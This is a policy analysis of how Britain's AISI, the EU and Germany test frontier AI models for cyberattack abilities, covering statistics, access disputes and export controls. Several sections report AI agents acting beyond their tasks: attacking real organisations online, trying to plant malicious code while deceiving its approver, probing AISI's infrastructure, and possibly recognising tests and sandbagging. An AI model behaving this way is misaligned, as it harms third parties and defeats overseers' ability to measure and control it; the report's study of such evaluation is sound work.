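CAISI's published cyber results include an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. CAISI found it only a modest improvement on another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1. The joint Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July 2026, after CAISI had reportedly been told to stop issuing public reports, so the ban evidently had exceptions. Both models came from a Chinese developer and were already available when the evaluations appeared, so these results don't show what CAISI finds in unreleased American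 models.

### Can ten attempts separate two models?

It is tempting to read the table as showing that the later Mythos Preview was twice as good as the earlier one. Ten attempts can't establish that. Each model has a true success rate, which AISI would see if it ran the test thousands of times. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, estimates where that rate lies:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

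half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 of 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%, so both versions could easily have a true rate of 45%.

Overlapping intervals aren't conclusive on their own, but a direct comparison gives the same result. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. Ten attempts can still distinguish models that differ greatly in ability. Two equally good models would produce a gap as large as the one between Kimi K3's single success and the best model's seven only about 2% of the time.

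To tell a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, the testers need many more runs. The usual formula for the number per model is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

The 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

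The later Mythos Preview was probably better, since it also completed a range that its predecessor could not. The average number of steps completed also helps in comparing models, because it includes progress made in failed attempts. But a government shouldn't rank two models, or trigger a legal duty, just because one succeeded in three more attempts out of ten.

More runs wouldn't be very expensive. AISI puts a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600. Newer models may cost more, but limited time with the model and the work of checking transcripts are more plausible reasons than money for stopping at ten. AISI has released a free tool that repeats each test only until the estimate is good enough (AISI, 2026).

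Even 42 runs would only measure success on one simulated network. Testers who want to know about company networks in general need more ranges.

### Comparing models with human experts

AISI tracks models' progress over several years by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each short task takes an expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when it could use up to 2.5 million tokens.

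In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. In May AISI said it was too early to tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

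The human times are rough because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small budget. The 14-hour horizon that AISI reported in July is longer than any task in the suite as it stood in May, so it seems to depend on extrapolation.

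The direction of the trend is much more certain than its exact speed. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's separate work on software tasks gave 4.2 months.

### Would the attack work on a defended network?

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have had no defenders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also make sure that a route to the goal exists. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

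*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task proves a lower bound on a model's ability, meaning the model can do at least that much. It is much less clear how far that ability carries over to another setting.

The best recent evidence on harder targets comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With this many challenges, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

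OpenAI's own experts got further with Astra. In their assessments, it took over a computer through its browser and, separately, combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the company's Critical level. The two sets of results are compatible because they involved different targets and methods, but they show that a national body could miss an important ability if it relied on one test suite. AISI's September post on Astra instead examines whether the model attacks targets it was never told to attack. In simulations, it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

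Sceptics doubt that high scores mean much outside the laboratory, and they are right to warn against treating a cyber range score as a forecast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. But customers received GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and AISI's tests of its ability could not show what criminals would do with it. The absence of a catastrophe in the few months after launch is therefore weak evidence about what happens when similar abilities become available without safeguards.

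### When a model recognises the test

Another weakness of all these results is that the model may realise it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of Astra's safety that such awareness limits what its alignment evaluations show. This can be hard to prevent. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its human operators was.

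A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would with an ordinary customer. It might also mistake a real system for part of a simulation and attack it without restraint. Repeating the test won't fix these problems, because the same bias can affect every run. Testers can make their environments more realistic and look for signs of sandbagging in a model's behaviour or internals, but they cannot yet rule it out, so a poor score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

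### Why isolation matters

In July 2026 AISI compared an old cyber range with a new one by testing seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

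AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the agents' full ability. It had not told them to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

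These figures aren't a reliable guide to the rate in other settings. Some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

The actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July, because AISI relied on general network monitoring instead of watching the test as it ran. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block an agent, tighter network controls, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test.

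Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic, since a real attacker can go online, and a model may score lower without that access. Testers can restore much of the realism by copying the necessary tools onto a local server beforehand. A test of a closed model can't be completely offline, because the model runs on the developer's computers. Testers can allow a connection to those computers alone and keep the machines the agent controls off the internet.

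### What a national body needs

AISI's figures are detailed enough to estimate roughly what a testing body would need. The estimates below are for a body that tests only cyber abilities and uses AISI's free testing software.

| Resource | What the body needs | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| People | Security researchers, engineers who run the models, platform security staff, statisticians and experts who attack safeguards | About ten, with two people for each job |
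| Tasks and ranges | Private short tasks, timed human attempts, and several ranges, including defended ones | About 100 tasks and at least two ranges, with regular replacements |
| Computing | Repeated runs at large budgets, plus hardware for open-weight models | About $12,000 per closed model at AISI's reported costs |
| Secure handling | Protected accounts, cleared staff and a procedure for reporting new flaws | In place before a developer grants access |
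| Isolation | Separate machines, blocked internet access, live monitoring and a way to stop every run | For every test |

The estimated computing cost is about $12,000. Five attempts at each of 96 short tasks, at AISI's average of about $10 per run, come to $4,800, and 42 attempts at each of two ranges, at $85 per run, come to $7,140. Even if newer models cost ten times as much to run, a full test would take little more than 1% of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. Costs will rise as ranges get longer, because tasks that take a person a week can take a model billions of tokens. At the same price per token, an attempt that used one billion would cost $850.

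Staff time is a tighter limit. Reviewing the transcripts of the 480 short runs at 15 minutes each would take one person 120 hours, or three working weeks. Many access periods are no longer than that, and the runs on the ranges would still need review. Automated monitors can reduce the work, but people still have to check the suspicious cases.

Building the tests takes longer still. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent thousands of hours on its first suites, which covered other risks as well as cyberattacks. A new body could start with public benchmarks, but models may have seen the answers in training or may find them online. It also can't rely on AISI's older ranges for long, because the best models already complete one of them, The Last Ones, in most attempts. Once every leading model completes a range, it no longer measures differences between them.

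Secure handling protects the developer's secrets and any details a tester may hold of flaws that a software company hasn't fixed. OpenAI withheld the names of the products in which Astra had found flaws because users might still be exposed. A national body would also need to keep such details secret and have a quick way to warn the product's maker. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how to give outside testers access securely. According to Smart Thinking's summary, its principles are that testers should get only the access they need, keep as little data as possible and lose access when the work ends.

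A testing body also has to defend its own computers against the models it tests. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's cloud systems. During one faulty cyber test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI said the attempt could have worked on a less secure system. A small team would be taking a serious risk if it spent its whole budget on hacking experts and put off securing its platform.

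## Can European testers get American models before release?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can usually get American models before release, but in September 2026 it did not get early access to at least one important model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only after their release. Both bodies need the developers' consent, and since June 2026 the developers have also had to consider what the US government will allow.

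### Five months for Mythos, one week for Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to organisations it had picked. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of 12 American technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. AISI published its assessment about a week after the announcement.

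The rest of Europe knew much less. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how Mythos worked from these talks, but it could not test the model. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but did not say whether it had access to Mythos.

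Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the market. The Commission has a clear right to test a model only once it is on the EU market, so it has the least power over models that developers consider too dangerous to sell.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen asking for ENISA to get access, according to Clubic. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. In early June, Semafor reported that Anthropic would offer the EU the use of Mythos to close security holes.

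The handover took until September, five months after the April announcement. On 10 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to the Preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, which fits a count from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June. ENISA got Astra much faster, about a week after OpenAI launched it on 3 September.

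| Model | Release | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organisations | Published its assessment in April | Declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June, with Mythos 5 going only to selected partners | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it before release | Got access about a week after launch |
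| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September, to US organisations only | Did not get it | Did not get it at that stage |

The Commission appears to have obtained this access by agreement. Its spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) says Brussels had been negotiating. The Commission did not claim to have used Article 92 of the AI Act, which contains the power to test a model. Clubic calls the handover one of the first practical uses of Article 55, but that article sets out developers' own duties.

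The law may still have helped, since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, less than six weeks before it confirmed the access to Mythos 5, and it had said that it would ask for models if necessary. But the US government's involvement could also explain the delay. For most of June, Anthropic needed an American licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone in Europe. After that restriction ended, it was still coordinating with Washington over which foreign partners could have the model.

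### The June export controls

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that "foreign person" in the export rules includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. On its face, the letter therefore covered AISI and ENISA as well as ordinary customers.

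The letter led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, although it did not require the company to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations.

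The letter cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about military intelligence some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that provision against all foreigners. The provision was aimed at Russian and Chinese spies, but it came to cover others too, including a cybersecurity agency in Athens.

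The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. Its export bureau had said the opposite about remote access to cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the bureau the authority that the department assumed in its letter the bureau already had.

The government's best reply is probably that someone with access to a model could extract part of the technology through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code from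 it.

A court may never settle the question, because Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models. This wording lets the department send another letter if it changes its assessment, so European testers can't assume that the June controls won't be repeated.

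Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told Congress in July that the government's decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. This suggests that government testing played a larger role than press accounts indicated in June, but it doesn't establish that CAISI recommended the controls.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also reports that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check CAISI's view while it keeps its findings private.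 But if Anthropic is right, the controls denied American allies an ability they could already get from China.

The dispute also improved the American testers' position. Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised that its technical staff would work alongside the partners and that it would provide computing power for their tests. It made no similar promise to any other government.

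### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. When announcing the model, Anthropic said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

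A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when POLITICO reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A senior American official told POLITICO that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of assessing Mythos Preview in April, attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and testing Astra before September. The official may have meant that American testers had always tested models before the British did. Another Bloomberg report, carried by Business Standard, calls the request a change of policy.

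It is also unclear how many models AISI missed. Two days before POLITICO's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

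Asking to test first can have the same effect as asking for exclusive access. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, finishes Tarn-5 thirty days before the first outside customers receive it. If American testers take all thirty days, AISI can't begin until those customers have the model. If the Americans finish in fifteen, AISI has about ten working days, enough for its standard tests but not for the more thorough ones that take several weeks.

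On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI models before release. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government had worked with Washington to retain AISI's access. According to the Telegraph, he had lobbied for the change himself. Narayan also said that a recent summit with King Charles III had got ministers and technology executives talking.

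Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not among the companies in the reported request, so this example doesn't show that AISI will receive the next Anthropic or OpenAI model in time. The reported reversal also concerned only Britain. ENISA had access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by 9 October, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), but that doesn't mean it will get their successors before launch.

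### Is it reasonable to test at home first?

The American official gave a sensible reason for the request, which was that the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared new models with partners. Early access to a model that can find unknown software flaws gives users time to fix them before attackers find them, and any government would want its own agencies and power companies to have that time first. Mint suggests that officials may also worry about giving foreign governments powerful models that the United States has not yet assessed. A government that receives such a model for testing could also use it to attack other countries. Each additional tester also adds a place from which someone could steal an account or a list of unpatched flaws.

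These reasons justify only a short head start. American and European organisations use much of the same software, so when a British tester reports a flaw to the software's maker, the fix can also protect hospitals in Ohio. A second team may also find problems the first missed, such as another jailbreak like the one AISI found in GPT-5.5.

European officials have responded mostly with concern about dependence. In its July 2026 plan for AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the most capable models. Claudia Plattner, head of the BSI, told POLITICO that the availability of tools like Mythos had profound implications for national and European security and sovereignty. The British government, which has less interest in a dispute, said only that no country could tackle the risks alone.

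Europeans also have a practical argument, which I find stronger than the appeal to sovereignty.

 

ENISA waited five months for access to Mythos, and the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about five months. If European defenders wait that long for an American model, attackers may by then be close to having a similar one that they can download and run without safeguards.

The sovereignty argument also has a weakness, because Europe will keep needing permission to test the most capable models if it leaves building them to others. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has suggested that Europe should not try to win the race at the frontier, according to LB.ua. The Commission's plan does call for urgent, large-scale investment in European frontier AI, but that won't produce a rival to Mythos in time for the next dispute. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking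 da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that ENISA can test models from the French company Mistral. ENISA can also test Chinese open-weight models, but neither kind of test can reveal what an unreleased American model can do.

### The Blueprint for structured access

The Commission's main response to the access problem is a planned "European Blueprint for structured access", scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Under structured access, a developer gives a model to selected users, often in stages, before or instead of releasing it to everyone. The Commission is drawing up the Blueprint with ENISA as guidance for developers whose models have advanced cyber abilities, and it will create no new duties for them. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the wider plan as mostly recommendations.

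According to the Commission's plan, the Blueprint should contain:

- criteria for deciding which EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers can have access
- security conditions that these organisations must meet
- a mechanism that simplifies access, encourages developers to announce their trusted-access programmes early, and helps European users share what they learn
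- contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access

The Blueprint is mainly for defenders who want to use a model to find and fix flaws. The Commission treats evaluation before release as a separate project. A developer could therefore follow the Blueprint fully without letting any European body test its model before launch. Early notice would still let testers prepare their experiments before the model arrived, as AISI does.

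Developers have a modest incentive to cooperate. The Code of Practice gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, so a company that follows the Blueprint could count doing so towards its management of systemic risk. Clear security conditions could also help a developer persuade the US government that a European partner is safe to include.

The contingency measures would have been severely tested in June, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models on a Friday night without warning. A good plan could name substitute models and decide in advance who switches critical systems to them, but it could not make an American company violate an export control.

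### What can a member state bargain with?

Market access is the EU's most obvious strength, but a single member state can do little with it. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so Germany or Spain cannot use that law to keep Tarn-5 off the market until national testers have seen it. Threatening to block a model would also work better for some models than others. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product for hundreds of millions of people, so losing European customers would hurt the company. It gave Mythos 5 to only a small group, so it had little European revenue to lose. Blocking a popular model would also harm the European companies that use it. Clubic notes that the United States treats European technology rules as a trade issue.

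A tester's *expertise* gives a developer a reason to want the test. The Decoder argues that Europe's real problem in April was that it had no body that could work with developers at AISI's technical level. Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, so it wasn't refusing to deal with Europe altogether. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but struggled to recruit because of rigid pay scales and a hiring process that took months. It has since brought in a consortium of Capgemini, Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory to help assess cyber risks, according to IT Pro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

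The Decoder's explanation fits the events of April better than those of September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 even though AISI was no less skilled. A member state that builds a good team can expect developers to talk to it, but it will still need diplomats when the White House objects.

*Secure facilities* address the American worry about leaks if a national laboratory can show how it protects its accounts and test records. A member state could also promise to report serious flaws to the software's maker and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as soon as it found them. This would cost very little and would address the White House's wish to secure American systems first.

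*Joint purchasing* would make European governments a more valuable customer. The Commission says it will explore joint procurement with member states when they need timely access to a frontier model for general use. A large buyer could ask for an early look at the next model, advance notice of any withdrawal and continued access to the older version. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and paying more would not remove that concern. A contract would not override an export control either, so buyers should at least secure the right to stop paying if they lose access to the model.

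## Which bodies in the EU and its member states can test models today?

Several European bodies can now test frontier models in some way, but none has a public record like that of Britain's AISI. The AI Office has the legal powers and some hired experts, while ENISA has access to the models. Germany opened a testing institute in August 2026 without a long-term budget, and France has linked four existing organisations instead of founding a new one. The European Commission also plans two new testing projects with similar names but very different purposes.

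### The AI Office and its contractors

The AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can legally require developers to provide access to a model. Its staff numbers include lawyers and policy staff, so they don't show how many people could run a cyber range.

The office buys some of the skills it lacks from a consortium of Capgemini, Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. Using these contractors could create a conflict of interest, because a large consultancy that helps clients adopt AI may well do business with the developers. The Commission has to consider such ties before it appoints an outside expert to test a model, so it could find that a contractor is unsuitable when it needs one.

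Much of the office's evidence comes from tests that others have run. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must attach any available reports by external evaluators to its Model Report, as the European Commission notes in its July 2026 Action Plan. Officials can then read the evaluators' findings about a model they have never used themselves, although they did not choose the evaluators or the tests.

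The office also follows the field more generally. On 16 November, according to Uuk, it briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, on model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. An office can prepare such a briefing largely from published results.

### ENISA and the Chinese open-weight models

ENISA helps EU institutions and member states with cybersecurity but has no power to enforce the AI Act. It has had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra since September. Public reports have covered this access much more than ENISA's findings, so outsiders can't judge how good its tests are.

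EU agencies are also testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). They don't need anyone's consent to do this. Because the models run on the agencies' own machines, their questions, which may contain details of unpatched flaws, never reach a company in China.

Ofonagoro stresses that a locally hosted model still requires testing, access controls and oversight. A model on a government server can still write insecure code or misuse the tools its operators give it.

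These tests can show what criminals could do with a model that anybody can download. They can also help determine whether European defenders should use it themselves, perhaps as a substitute if an American developer withdraws access. The European Commission is keen on defensive use and wants critical sectors to start using the models already available, including open ones, to find flaws.

A new team can also practise on open-weight models before it asks a developer for an unreleased one. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much testers can learn from an open-weight model. But these models are months behind the best closed ones, so testing them gives Europe no early warning about the next American model.

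### Two EU projects for different users

The European Commission's Action Plan includes an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models and a "secure testing platform" for AI in cybersecurity. The Commission says the two are different and need different skills and resources.

| | EU evaluation capacity | Secure testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To assess a model's systemic risks and the developer's protections | To find out how well a model works in cyber defence |
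| Who runs it | A body or group still to come from a Commission call | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre |
| Main users | Developers and the AI Office | Operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities |
| Subjects | Cybersecurity, with biotechnology and other areas also possible | Cybersecurity only |
| Planned date | 2027 | End of 2026 |

Suppose the fictional developer Tarn wants to launch Tarn-5 in October 2027. That summer, it asks the evaluation capacity to act as its external evaluator. The testers check whether Tarn-5 can break into a company network and whether Tarn's filters would stop a customer from using it that way. Tarn receives the testers' report and has to submit it to the AI Office with the Model Report.

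Tarn can't present the report as official approval. The capacity will not be a "conformity assessment body", the EU's term for an organisation that checks a product against legal requirements and can certify it. Tarn still has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can disagree.

Suppose a Portuguese electricity company wants to know whether Tarn-5 could find and repair flaws in its control software. The company obtains its own access to the model, then uses its access key on the testing platform to try the model on a simulated power network. It pays its own costs, brings its own tools and is responsible for its own methods. ENISA combines the results and, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, controls who can use the platform. Even a successful trial might not show whether a criminal could get past Tarn's filters.

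Users supply their own access keys, so the platform won't help anyone obtain a model that its developer has withheld. The combined results may also be hard to interpret, because two companies can test the same model with different tools and budgets.

The platform should be cheaper and quicker to build than the evaluation capacity. The JRC already manages a platform that the Commission could upgrade. ENISA and the JRC will adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can contribute their own ranges and may receive combined test results in return.

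The evaluators would need at least some ranges that nobody else uses. Sharing ranges between the two projects would save money, since a simulated power network is useful to both. But if dozens of companies run models on a range, descriptions of it may end up online or in training data, and a later model could recognise the network and reproduce a known way in.

The evaluation capacity also has an awkward double role, helping developers comply with the AI Act and the Code while supporting the AI Office's supervision. It will issue early warnings when it identifies risks. A developer might prefer a private evaluator with looser ties to the regulator, but signatories to the Code also have to give the AI Office private evaluators' reports, which narrows the difference.

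### The criteria for evaluators, and progress so far

The European Commission also promises to propose criteria for external evaluators under the Code, clarify what qualifications they need and arrange exchanges between evaluators and other experts. The Code makes an exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, but without an agreed definition of "qualified", it is hard to check whether a developer's claim is true. Published criteria would let the AI Office identify firms that the developer could have hired.

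The Commission shouldn't make the criteria too strict, however. If it required years of experience with unreleased frontier models, it would exclude almost every European newcomer and give developers a better excuse. It could let a new team demonstrate its skills on open-weight models. The plan's list of key actions gives dates for the evaluation capacity and the platform, but doesn't include the criteria.

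The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the evaluation capacity should be operational in 2027. Henna Virkkunen gave a slightly more ambitious target in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, "aiming to be operational by 2027". Both also say that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they enter the EU market. The Act puts that duty on developers, although the wording could suggest that an EU body will do the evaluating.

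Little information on the projects' progress is public. The AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum on the Action Plan on 16 November, but Uuk's summary of the meeting doesn't mention whether the call for the evaluation capacity has opened or whether the platform is on schedule. The Commission's descriptions of the two projects include no budget or staff numbers. The €200 million that the plan mentions for AI in cybersecurity is for research and development.

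A launch in 2027 is possible, but the schedule looks tight. The Commission must run the call and choose a winner, who must then recruit testers and build private tasks.

### Germany's institute opens before anyone has designed it

Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an institute to assess advanced AI models. Legal researchers Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes more than two years earlier, in Seoul.

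Mythos probably gave the government its sense of urgency. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* that the government at first could not get access to the model. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said the new institute should have world-class experts who could quickly test models like Mythos and advise the government on them. He named Britain's AISI as an example to follow.

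The interior and digital ministries, which lead the project, decided to start quickly and settle the design later. In its first phase the institute is a "virtual" body built around two existing agencies, the cyber agency BSI (Federal Office for Information Security) and the Bundesnetzagentur. The Bundesnetzagentur regulates networks such as energy and telecommunications and is now also Germany's main authority for the AI Act.

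A spokesperson for the digital ministry said in early August that this core was already working. On 31 August the ministries announced that the institute, now named AISI Deutschland, had begun work in Berlin. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) notes that the launch had no photo opportunity.

An institute that has officially opened may not yet have any tests to report. In late October, mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, drawing on the government's answers to parliamentary questions, reported that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not run its own tests of the model. By then, ENISA had had access to Mythos 5 for at least six weeks. The BSI had, however, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

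### What will the German institute test?

For now, the BSI handles "security" and the Bundesnetzagentur handles "safety". According to dpa-AFX, security means protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse, while safety means preventing unintended faults, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical program missing a tumour.

This division works for ordinary products but suits frontier models poorly. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into real companies' systems during tests, the attacks were a safety problem because nobody had intended them, but it takes a security expert to understand what the models did. If each agency handles only its own half, neither will cover the most worrying cases.

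The institute's long-term scope is also undecided. Pralle and colleagues interpret the June decision as mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has promised a second phase with more subjects and capacity. Outside proposals would add biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control over a model, which would bring the institute's scope close to AISI's. The government also wants the institute to assess the opportunities that AI models offer Germany and to pass relevant findings to business and civil society.

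Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute shouldn't limit itself to the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes, for example, could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. They accept that too wide a definition would leave the institute's staff with too much to cover. That is a serious danger for a body without a settled budget, so it would be better to do one kind of test well first. Cybersecurity is the natural choice because the BSI already has the specialists.

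Developers would also benefit from a clear answer, because they will be more cautious about sharing an unreleased model if their scientific partner might later take on regulatory tasks.

### Money, pay and legal form

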